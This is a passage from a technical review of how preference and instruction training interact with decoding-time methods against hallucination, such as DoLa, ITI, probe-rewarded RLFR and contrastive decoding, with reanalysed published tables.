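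In Li and colleagues' original experiments, ITI changed predictions more after instruction tuning than before it. DoLa's plausibility cut-off keeps it from changing the tokens a model is most confident about, but DoLa can still have a large effect by changing other tokens.

Shi and colleagues report results for DoLa on both Llama-2-7B and its chat version, so we can calculate the interaction between DoLa and chat training. Each entry is the change from greedy decoding, in points of accuracy for the first three tasks and of ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, for the last two.

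| Task | DoLa on Llama-2-7B | DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | −0.9 | +2.1 | +3.0 |
| StrategyQA | +1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| GSM8K | +1.5 | −2.7 | −4.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries | −0.8 | −5.7 | −4.9 |
| XSum summaries | −1.3 | −7.6 | −6.3 |

The interactions on the two question-answering sets, which come closest to testing factual knowledge, are small and opposite in sign. The large losses are on summaries, and Shi and colleagues noticed that the chat model often failed to stop writing under DoLa. That would also explain why DoLa lowered the chat model's factual precision on FActScore from 44.7% to 36.4%, while the other 13 methods all scored between 44.1% and 47.8%. Shi and colleagues didn't run FActScore on the base model. But Tian and colleagues measured a small gain from DoLa on the same chat model's biographies, so the loss probably depends on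 how each group implemented DoLa or ended the answers.

So a trained model's answers can change little with temperature but still change a lot under DoLa, becoming either more or less accurate. Increased confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones after training would be a more serious obstacle for a decoder.

### Errors that become confident

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF make a model's confidence less reliable even when accuracy improves. The cause is not well understood. One candidate was a group of "entropy neurons", which adjust how widely a model spreads its probability without favouring particular tokens. But Du (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that these neurons don't account for the difference in confidence between base and post-trained models.

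*The Alignment Paradox* measures the effect on factual errors. The researchers asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 short questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, using greedy decoding. They defined an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. Two annotators checked 500 of these and confirmed 493 as factual errors. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of answers at or above that confidence that were wrong.

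| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1× | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4× | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7× | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0× | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8× | 3.7% → 23.5% |

The multiples are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors, but the last column shows that confidence did become less reliable. A confidence of 0.95 was a fair guide to accuracy in the base models but a poor one after tuning.

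The exact figures are uncertain because tuning lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 points in these results but raises it by 9 to 15 points in the same paper's breakdown by dataset. Confident errors become much more common after tuning in both sets of results.

Part of the increase comes from the chat format (the special markers and wording around a question) rather than from the weights. Removing this format cut confident errors from 637 to 108 on LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 18 for the base model. The format therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase on LLaMA-3-8B, 66% on Qwen3-8B and 49% on Mistral-7B, which hardly supports the paper's conclusion that changes to the weights dominate. An experiment on combined gains could easily confuse the effects of the format and the weights, because testers usually apply the chat format only to the trained model.

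The researchers also followed Tülu 3, an openly documented model, through its training. The last stage, RLVR, is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. All four versions of the model gave answers of about three tokens, so differences in length don't distort the comparison.

| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that were wrong | Entropy of the first token |
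|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama-3.1-8B) | 63 | 4.1% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 258 | 8.0% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 621 | 11.6% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 852 | 13.5% | 1.94 |

This DPO stage used general preferences, not pairs ranked by factuality, so FactTune and similar methods might have a different effect.

Confident errors are a particular problem for methods that sample several answers and look for agreement. The researchers drew ten samples per question at temperature 0.7, and the models repeated the same wrong answer for 68.4% of the confident errors. In two of the tuned models, the right answer appeared in only 6% to 7% of samples. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how much they disagree. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct answer, was 0.78 on base models and 0.51 on tuned ones, which is almost no better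 than guessing.

The damage may be smaller than that fall suggests. A similar test of agreement among samples, limited to answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, gave 0.52 and 0.54. If the figure of 0.51 also comes from confident answers, semantic entropy may still work on the rest.

### Late layers and the distance to the right answer

To find out where this confidence arises, the researchers applied Mistral-7B's vocabulary head to its intermediate layers, as DoLa does, and tracked the margin between the two highest logits. The margin stayed below about 0.3 through layer 26 of 32, then rose above 4 within three layers. It changed in almost the same way across layers for confident right answers and confident wrong ones.

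The large final margin partly results from selecting confident answers. If the leading token has a probability of 95%, no other token can have more than 5%, so the margin must be at least log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. The base model's rare confident answers showed the same late rise. Training changed how often that rise occurred on wrong answers.

The late rise is still a problem for DoLa, because it means the earlier layers hardly distinguish between the leading candidates, much as Yu and colleagues found in Llama-3.1.

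In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the right answer's first token also trailed the leading token by 9.8 logits on average. Its median rank was 6 on TriviaQA, which asks about better-known facts, and 42 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure ones. Even when it was among the top five tokens, the median gap was about 5 logits. DoLa usually excludes tokens more than about 2.3 logits behind the leading one, so the published method couldn't have chosen the right answer in most of these cases.

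### Inference-time defences and the choice of errors

*The Alignment Paradox* tests five defences on confident errors, together with an equal number of confident correct answers. An error counted as removed if the model corrected it, hedged or declined to answer. The researchers considered a defence acceptable only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers. These are the results they report for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct:

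| Defence | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for caution | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Asking the model to review its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Agreement among samples | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Declining when entropy is high | 4.8% | 97.0% |

DoLa did best, but its 8.3% is only 27 of 324 errors. The version tested was also simplified. It subtracts 0.2 times a fixed late layer's logits from the final logits and has no cut-off.

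Results for four other tuned models make even that small gain doubtful. The researchers included ordinary greedy decoding as a control, and it also "removed" some errors, presumably because the test setup differed slightly from the one that had produced those errors.

| Model | Removed by greedy control | Removed by simplified DoLa | Correct answers kept with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | 99.5% |
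| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | 80.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.2% | 3.4% | 99.0% |
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO | 0.5% | 2.2% | 98.3% |

On the three models where DoLa kept enough correct answers, it beat the control by only 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

The limit of about 8% also depends on the 97% rule. The cautious prompt removed 74.8% of Qwen3-8B's confident errors, but also a third of its correct answers. A developer of a medical system might accept that loss.

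The researchers conclude that decoding-time methods cannot undo what training has done to the margins, and that the remedy must lie in training. Their evidence is fairly good for the errors they tested, but much weaker for decoding-time methods in general, because these errors are by definition the ones such methods can least change. A shift in log-odds that corrects a wrong answer the model only narrowly prefers will not correct one to which it gives 95% probability, whether or not the model has had any training.

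Confident errors were also a small part of the total, making up 5% to 16% of the tuned models' wrong answers in the counts for the five pairs. In the same counts, the number of errors below 0.95 hardly fell on any model and rose by up to 18% on some. The breakdown by dataset, which has different accuracy figures, shows these errors falling by 24% to 30% instead. In both cases, most errors remained in the range where a decoder might change them, although they may have moved closer to 0.95.

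The researchers also didn't run the five defences on the base models, so their results can't show that training reduced the benefit. To test that, they could have applied each defence to all the errors of the base and trained models, grouped by confidence. If DoLa corrected the same share of errors in each group before and after training, any loss of benefit would come from errors moving into the confident groups. A smaller share within each group after training would mean that training had also weakened DoLa's signal.

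### DPO with a limit on the margin

The paper's own remedy is a form of DPO that stops pushing two answers apart once the gap is large enough. In plain DPO the push weakens as the gap grows but never reaches zero. If the model doesn't know the fact in question, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more certain of the preferred answer without learning anything that supports it. The bounded version replaces the loss with

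L = −log σ( min( βΔ, M ) ), where M = 3.8 × exp( −H_ref / log V )

Δ is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss, H_ref is the entropy of the frozen model's first-token prediction, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Once βΔ reaches M, the pair no longer affects training. When H_ref is zero, M is 3.8, which corresponds to a 97.8% chance that the preferred answer wins. For Mistral-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, an entropy of 3 lowers M to about 2.8. The method therefore allows less separation between the two answers where the frozen model's prediction had higher entropy. Chaduvula and colleagues' F-DPO, which adds a margin, does nearly the opposite.

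The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on 3,000 general preference pairs for up to ten passes through the data:

| Passes | Plain DPO: confident errors | Plain DPO: accuracy | Bounded DPO: confident errors | Bounded DPO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,615 | 47.8% | 1,615 | 47.8% |
| 1 | 1,630 | 47.6% | 1,591 | 47.6% |
| 5 | 2,045 | 45.8% | 1,610 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 43.8% | 1,559 | 47.6% |
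| 10 | 2,137 | 42.9% | 1,480 | 47.6% |

The paper's main result is that bounded DPO made 35.3% fewer confident errors than plain DPO after eight passes, mostly because plain DPO got worse. Compared with the model before training, bounded DPO made only 3.5% fewer confident errors and was no more accurate. After one pass, bounded and plain DPO differed by 2.4%. Bounded DPO therefore mainly protects against overtraining and doesn't correct the confidence produced by earlier instruction tuning.

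Its effect on detecting errors is more relevant to combining methods. Among confident answers, final-layer entropy separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.615 after plain DPO and 0.781 after bounded DPO. The researchers then had the model decline to answer when its uncertainty was high, and calculated the net gain as errors removed minus correct answers lost. The net gain was 21 answers before preference training, 8 after plain DPO and 54 after bounded DPO. Taken at face value, these results show that plain DPO reduces the benefit of a decoding-time method and bounded DPO increases it. But the figures of 21 and 8 also appear elsewhere in the paper for a different method and a different model, so the three figures may not come from one matched experiment.

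The researchers did not run DoLa on the bounded model. DoLa probably wouldn't have gained much on confident errors. After ten passes, the average first-token margin was 3.77 with the bound and 4.51 without it. That difference of 0.74 is small compared with the 9.8 logits by which the right answer trailed in Mistral-7B's confident errors. Errors closer to the boundary might benefit more, but nobody has tested this.

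### Do truth-related attention heads survive training?

ITI needs attention heads whose activations distinguish true from false answers, regardless of the right answer's rank at the last layer. *The Alignment Paradox* found that probes could still separate true from false answers after DPO. If training changed which heads do this, a developer would have to search for them again and might find weaker ones.

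Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, compared the heads of related models. They gave each model a passage, a question and either a correct or a hallucinated answer, then trained one probe per head, much as ITI does. A head's truth score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples.

Truth scores from language models correlated at 0.77 to 0.98 with those from versions trained further to process images. Probing Vicuna-7B and its image-processing descendants on different datasets lowered the correlation to 0.51 to 0.64. With Mistral-7B, which doesn't descend from the same base model, the correlation was only 0.04 to 0.08.

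The likely reason is that fine-tuning barely changes the attention heads. The average difference in head weights was about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Choi and colleagues add that most of the change is in early layers, while 80% of LLaVA-1.5's top 20 heads are in layers 10 to 31. The 80% figure is weak evidence, because those layers contain 69% of the model's heads.

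These scores measure whether a head reflects agreement with a supplied passage, whereas ITI usually targets facts recalled from memory. The correlations above also concern training on images, not DPO. Du's comparison is closer to what ITI requires. Across several model families, the truth direction was very similar in base and trained models, and the base model's direction also worked for interventions on the trained model. The refusal direction changed more and transferred less well.

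Because the heads and directions are inherited, ITI can probably still find its signal after training, but it may not gain as much. In the earlier example, a head averages (1.0, 0.4) over true answers and (0.4, −0.4) over false ones. If training adds (0.6, 0.8) to the head's output for every answer, the averages become (1.6, 1.2) and (1.0, 0.4). Their difference is the same, so ITI would find the same direction, and a new probe would be exactly as accurate as before. But training has already pushed the head in that direction, so a second push could add little. High correlations are therefore compatible both with gains that add and with gains that overlap completely. An experimenter could distinguish these cases by measuring how far training moves the heads along the truth direction while the model is writing.

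Choi and colleagues also tested whether a base model's scores can improve models fine-tuned from it. Their method, TruthProbe, multiplies each head's output by a factor that rises with that head's truth score. On HaluEval, where a model has to tell factual answers from hallucinated ones, scores from Llama-2-7B raised Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 38.9% to 48.5%. Vicuna's own scores left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 38.5%. Most of the gain from Llama's scores seems to come from Vicuna giving one of the two labels more often, since recall rose from 9% to 69% while accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the base model's scores raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

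On TruthfulQA, which supplies no passage, the effects were small. Llama-2-7B-Chat's truthfulness was 56.4% with neither method, 57.6% with ITI, and 56.9% with TruthProbe using the base model's scores. There is no matching result for the base model, so the gains may be small because chat training had already made some of the same improvement, or because the methods are weak.

The architecture of newer models may limit ITI more than their training does. *REAL* (2025) reports that ITI alone failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1 models, probably because of grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation. Choosing the heads by a different method made ITI's shift effective again. For these models, inheriting the base model's heads helps only if the developer has identified the right heads.

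## Systems that train the model and the inference procedure together

Most of the experiments so far added an existing decoding method to a model that had not been trained to work with it. Developers can instead train a model to work with a particular inference procedure, or use preference data to build the decoder itself. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, took the first approach in February 2026 with RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). In its tests, training and inference together removed many more hallucinations than expected from their separate effects.

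### How RLFR finds and repairs doubtful claims

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies RLFR to Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google. The system uses four probes that read the model's activations. Two flag doubtful claims in an answer, and two score the model's attempts to repair those claims.

To train the two probes that make up the monitor, the researchers had Gemma write about 77,000 long answers to questions on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, split the answers into five million claims and checked each with a web search. It found 23% of the claims unsupported. One probe learned from these labels to mark where each claim starts and ends, and the other learned to estimate the chance that the claim is unsupported. The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers.

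When the estimated chance reaches 70%, the model receives a separate prompt stating that a student wrote the answer and a grader has questioned the claim. The model then writes a short passage that maintains, corrects or retracts the claim. In one case, an answer credited Babe Ruth with 12 World Series titles, and the repair changed the number to seven.

Before training, Gemma maintained 39% of the unsupported claims, and Gemini judged only 15% of its corrections successful. Retractions, which don't require knowing the right answer, succeeded 69% of the time.

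The two reward probes learned to predict Gemini's grades from about 628,000 graded repairs, one probe for corrections and one for retractions. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes 32 repairs for each doubtful claim, and training makes the repairs with above-average rewards more probable. The main rules for the reward are:

- A correction earns the probe's estimate that it succeeded, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.
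- A retraction earns 0.65 × (the probe's estimate − λ), with the same limits on the part in brackets.
- Maintaining the claim, or writing a vague repair, earns 0.
- An illegible repair earns −0.2.

The value of λ rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of the repairs, which discourages the model from always choosing retraction, the easier option. The reward probes score each repair using the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its own activations, only by writing different text.

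Using probes also makes the training affordable. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,000.

After training, the monitor runs while the model answers questions. The system inserts each repair directly after the doubtful claim, and the model continues writing from there. The system can also sample 32 repairs, find the most common type (maintaining, correcting or retracting the claim), and use the repair of that type with the highest probe score.

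### A combination that exceeds the sum

Prasad and colleagues tested the system on 999 held-out questions, with three random seeds for each condition. Their published counts are enough to fill all four cells. The table gives the average number of unsupported claims per answer. The count excludes claims that the model repaired and adds one for each true claim that it wrongly changed or withdrew.

| Unsupported claims per answer | Original Gemma | After RLFR training |
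|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 17.5 | 15.8 (10.0% fewer) |
| With monitor and inserted repairs | 12.0 (31.3% fewer) | 7.6 (56.6% fewer) |

The combination would remove 41.3% of the unsupported claims if the two reductions added, and 38.2% if each method removed a fixed share of whatever the other left. It actually removed 56.6%, so the interaction is positive on either scale. The observed reduction exceeds the additive prediction by about 15 points, ranging from 13 to 17 for individual seeds. Choosing the best of 32 repairs raises the combined reduction to 58.0%, the figure that Goodfire advertises.

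The main reason is that training taught the model to write repairs when the monitor prompts it. The reward depended only on the quality of repairs. When the researchers stored the repairs separately instead of inserting them, the original Gemma repaired 17% of the unsupported claims that the monitor caught, and the trained model repaired 52%. Without the monitor, the model is rarely prompted to use this skill, and the only remaining benefit of training is a 10% reduction in unsupported claims in ordinary text.

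That smaller reduction also appeared later in training. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted 50% of caught claims, up from 13%, but it made as many unsupported claims in ordinary text as before.

About nine of the 15 extra points come from the text that follows a repair. With repairs inserted, the original Gemma made 25.9% fewer unsupported claims, even when the repaired claims were still counted. (Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on the company's website, gives 24.9%.) For the trained model, this effect was 34.7 points. Goodfire suggests that a repair stops the model from building further claims on an error, and may also make it more careful in general. The other six points come from the repairs themselves, whose net effect grew from 5.4 to 11.8 points.

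The interaction does not depend on inserting the repairs. When they were stored separately, the monitor alone removed 6.3% of the unsupported claims, training alone removed 10.0%, and the two together removed 31.4%, again 15 points more than the sum of the separate reductions.

### Where the same system's gains overlap

Sampling 32 repairs and choosing among them is a decoding-time method too, and the published counts show how it combines with training. These figures again come from the runs with separately stored repairs:

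| Caught claims successfully repaired | One repair | Best of 32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.1% | 30.7% | +13.6 |
| After RLFR training | 52.2% | 55.3% | +3.1 |

The interaction is −10.5 points, and the gain is also much smaller after training when measured in log-odds. Training and repair selection use the same information: the probes that choose the best repair also supplied the training reward, so the model has already learned to write what they score highly.

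The overlap is only partial. For the trained model, choosing among 32 repairs raised the share of caught claims corrected from 16.5% to 22.9% and lowered the share retracted from 35.7% to 32.4%. A correction is more useful to a reader than a retraction, so the net gain of three points understates the benefit.

The probes also provide information that Gemma's own ratings don't. When the system used the probes to choose among 256 repairs from the untrained model, the chosen repairs succeeded 34.5% of the time. When it used Gemma's ratings of its own repairs, on a scale from 1 to 10, the rate was 21.8%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings instead of the probes' made the model hallucinate more.

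### How far to trust the RLFR result

Gemini graded both the repairs used to train the reward probes and the final test. If Gemini wrongly accepts a certain kind of repair, training will teach the model to write more repairs of that kind, and the test will count them as successes. This would inflate the score most in the cell that combines both methods, exaggerating the interaction. The nine points from later text are less exposed to this problem because they depend on Gemini's verdicts on ordinary claims, for which the model received no reward. Prasad and colleagues also checked labels by hand and published the graded answers.

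All seven authors work at Goodfire, which presents RLFR as the first demonstration of its research programme on guiding training with interpretability. The company has an interest in reporting a large improvement, and the result would be much more convincing if an independent group replicated it with a different grader.

Making fewer claims explains little of the reduction in unsupported claims. The original Gemma made 63.6 claims per answer and the trained model made 63.4. With the best of 32 repairs inserted, the number fell 7%, to 59.1, while unsupported claims fell 45% even before counting repairs. The number of claims that Gemini did not mark as unsupported rose from 46 to about 50 per answer. Some of these are claims Gemini could not verify, and some may belong to the repairs.

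A bigger reservation is that a hallucination counts as removed even though the false claim stays in the answer, followed by its repair. A retraction also doesn't tell the reader what is true. With one inserted repair per doubtful claim, the trained model corrected an average of 0.96 unsupported claims per answer and retracted 2.07. It also changed or withdrew 0.95 true claims that the monitor had flagged by mistake. The damage to true claims therefore cancels out the corrections, and almost all of the repairs' direct benefit comes from retractions.

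Training made the model more likely to give up true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The original Gemma maintained 38% of these claims, but the trained model maintained almost none. The reward for maintaining a claim is never above zero, even when the claim is true, so training gave the model no incentive to defend true claims.

In about 3% of answers, inserted repairs derailed the text. Asked about a Supreme Court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model began with a good correction, later wrote that it didn't know of any such case, and then repeatedly retracted its own statements about it. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, but those answers contained no inserted repairs, so the comparison doesn't show whether people would accept an answer with about six interruptions. The model's other abilities changed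 little, apart from a two-point loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

### Turning a preference-trained model into a decoder

The second approach uses preference training to build the comparison that a contrastive decoder needs. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (AAD) compares a model trained with DPO with the SFT model from which it started. It scores each token v by

log [ π_DPO(v) / π_SFT(v) ]

and chooses the highest-scoring token that passes the plausibility cut-off. This is DoLa's formula with the SFT model in place of the early layer and the DPO model in place of the last one.

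Suppose the SFT model gives Sydney 62% and Canberra 38% as the capital of Australia, and DPO changes these to 55% and 45%. Greedy decoding still picks Sydney. AAD picks Canberra, because its probability has grown by a factor of 1.18 while Sydney's has shrunk by a factor of 0.89. AAD therefore favors answers that training made more likely, even when the change was too small to alter the leading answer. This can also do harm, because if DPO had lowered a correct answer from 62% to 58%, AAD would no longer pick it.

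AAD's decoder uses only what training supplied. DeRa mixes the logits of the two models with strength λ, and AAD ranks the tokens that pass the cut-off as DeRa would if λ grew without limit. Before DPO, the two models are identical and every token has the same score. The decoder's gain on the untrained model therefore has no useful meaning, and neither does the usual interaction, which is calculated from that gain. A better test is whether stronger training reduces AAD's benefit.

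In the paper's comparison, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model twice on each of six preference datasets, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight. A separate reward model scored the answers. The scores have no fixed unit, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | LoRA, greedy | LoRA, AAD | Full, greedy | Full, AAD | AAD gain: LoRA → full |
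|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0.68 | 2.21 | 1.04 | 1.59 | 1.53 → 0.55 |
| Argilla | 2.48 | 5.64 | 3.64 | 5.25 | 3.16 → 1.61 |
| OpenRLHF | 4.54 | 7.28 | 4.91 | 6.26 | 2.74 → 1.35 |
| HH-RLHF | −1.83 | −0.97 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 → 0.11 |
| Skywork | 8.45 | 13.71 | 11.50 | 13.40 | 5.26 → 1.90 |
| Nectar | 1.45 | 3.63 | 2.46 | 3.45 | 2.18 → 0.99 |

Full fine-tuning improved greedy decoding on every dataset and cut AAD's gain by about half or more. The researchers explain that full fine-tuning puts more of the preference signal into the weights and leaves less for the decoder to add. The gains from training and decoding therefore overlap heavily, although AAD still improved all six fully fine-tuned models.

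More preference data has the opposite effect, because it makes the comparison between the two models more informative. With full fine-tuning on Skywork, AAD beat the better of two sampled answers in 51% of comparisons when training used 1% of the data, and in 75% when training used all the data. AAD's results were mixed on models trained with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

AAD also outperformed ordinary contrastive decoding. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama trained with DPO on Skywork, AAD scored 19.3 and greedy decoding scored 13.6. Ordinary contrastive decoding scored 13.1 when the weaker model was an unrelated 1-billion-parameter model and 10.9 when it was a 3-billion-parameter one. The weaker model evidently needs to differ from the main one in the quality that the developer wants to improve, and a generic small model differs in many other ways.

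AAD did less well with human raters than with the reward models. The raters preferred it to greedy decoding of the same DPO model in 58.7% of comparisons, but the 502 judgements were spread over four baselines, so this result is barely distinguishable from an even split. AAD also runs two models for each token, which roughly halves the speed on a single processor.

A developer can avoid that overhead by training the model on AAD's own output. The researchers built new DPO pairs with AAD answers as the preferred side and ordinary samples as the rejected side. On UltraFeedback, greedy decoding of the retrained models beat greedy decoding of the original DPO model in 58% to 62% of comparisons. A second round of retraining made the results worse. Retraining can thus reproduce part of the decoder's gain, as one would expect if the decoder mostly strengthens the effect of training. It is unknown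 whether any of this reduces factual errors, since the scores measure general preference.

### Learning what a hallucinated image looks like

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, hallucinate by describing objects that are not in the picture, often because those objects usually appear in such scenes. This is a failure of faithfulness to a supplied source, so results on these models apply to factual recall only by analogy. But researchers in this field have compared preference training and contrastive decoding more directly than those who study text.

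Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) runs the model twice, once with the image v and once with a noisy version v′, and combines the logits:

(1 + α) · logit(v) − α · logit(v′)

The noisy image should make the model rely on its expectations, and subtracting the second set of logits reduces their influence. If L is the log-odds of the right word with the real image and L′ with the noisy one, VCD produces

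L + α(L − L′)

The method therefore helps only if the noise makes the right word less probable relative to the wrong one. In an invented example with α = 0.5, the right word starts at 45%, or L = −0.2. If the noisy image gives L′ = −1.2, the result is +0.3, or 57%. If the noise barely affects the answer and L′ is −0.3, the result is −0.15, and the right word rises only to about 46%.

Preference data can supply a more useful contrast. Hallucination-induced optimization trains a second model to favour hallucinated answers and contrasts the original model with it during generation. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar without a second language model. It trains two copies of the image projection, a small module that converts the image into a form the language model can process, and keeps the rest of the model fixed. The positive copy learns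 to make the preferred answers probable, and the negative copy learns to do the same for the rejected, hallucinated ones. During generation, the negative copy replaces VCD's noisy image.

Separate training also avoids likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes the preferred answer less probable along with the rejected one. The lost probability can go to answers outside the pair, and Chen and colleagues blame this displacement for DPO's worse performance on general tasks. Their positive copy learns only from preferred answers, so training always pushes the probability of those answers up.

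The method, DCD, was tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B with four preference datasets. The ranges below cover the four versions of each trained model. The first column averages six benchmarks of general ability and hallucination. MMHal measures hallucination in open answers, and POPE tests whether the model can tell if a given object is in the image. The POPE figures are for its hardest questions, about objects that often appear alongside those in the image.

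| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average of six benchmarks | MMHal hallucination rate | POPE accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7 | 70% | 83.5% |
| VCD | 35.3 | 72% | 80.9% |
| DPO | 34.5 to 36.2 | 64% to 68% | 73.6% to 82.7% |
| DCD | 36.7 to 37.4 | 60% to 70% | 83.2% to 83.7% |

On the six-benchmark average, DCD beat DPO by 1.0 to 2.6 points with the same data, and VCD by 1.4 to 2.1 points. It was less successful at reducing hallucination itself. DPO had the lower hallucination rate on MMHal for three of the four datasets, and DCD's accuracy on the hard POPE questions was about the same as the original model's. On POPE's easiest questions, VCD reached 87.7%, higher than three of the four DCD versions, which contradicts the paper's claim that DCD outperforms VCD on every metric. DCD's clearest advantage is that it preserves abilities that DPO damages, though this may partly reflect a poorly tuned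 baseline, because one DPO model lost about ten points or more on all three POPE sets.

Chen and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately, using a preference dataset called BPO. The positive copy changes the weights that the model uses to answer, while the negative copy only supplies the decoder's contrast. If the positive-only version used ordinary decoding, the results form another four-cell comparison:

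| Score | Neither | Positive copy only | Negative copy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (open questions) | 23.7 | 24.3 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 39.2 | 39.4 | 40.2 | 39.5 |
| POPE | 84.7 | 85.7 | 86.3 | 86.2 |

On each benchmark, the combination gains half a point to one point less than the sum of the separate gains, and on two of them it does no better than the negative copy alone. The positive copy contributes so little that there is hardly any training gain to combine. Chen and colleagues suggest that earlier fine-tuning had already shown the model plenty of good answers but no hallucinated ones.

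### What visual contrast could add after DPO

Chen and colleagues compare VCD with DPO but do not run VCD on a DPO-trained model. The formula for VCD shows what would determine the result. If training adds t to the log-odds with the real image and t′ with the noisy one, the interaction in log-odds is

α(t − t′)

If DPO improves the answer equally with the real image and the noisy one, VCD's contribution does not change. If DPO teaches the model to use the image, the real run improves more than the noisy one (t > t′), and VCD should help more after training. If DPO mainly corrects the expectations the model falls back on when the image is unclear, the noisy run improves more, and VCD should help less.

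Some forms of preference training aim directly at a large difference between t and t′. They show the model the same answer with two images, one that fits the answer and one that doesn't, and train it to make the answer more probable with the first. In theory, this would strengthen VCD's signal if the effect carries over from mismatched images to noisy ones.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out a mathematical flaw in this kind of training: using two different images makes the prompts differ, so the prompt-dependent term in the derivation of DPO no longer cancels. Their method, IC-VCO, restores the cancellation by putting both images in one prompt and telling the model which one to describe. They also edit a single detail of each image instead of generating a new image, which stops the model from telling the pair apart by overall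 style.

| Average over five benchmarks | Original | DPO | IC-VCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B | 59.1 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 62.5 | 66.1 | 66.8 |

Both trained versions used the edited images. IC-VCO's advantage over DPO was three points on the first model and less than one on the second. On the AMBER benchmark's questions about how objects relate to each other, IC-VCO lowered the first model's score from 74.5% to 70.5%, while DPO raised it to 76.2%. Only 4% of the edited images had a changed relation, which may explain the drop. Deng and colleagues describe their method as complementary to decoding-time methods, but their main experiments compare it only with other forms of preference training.
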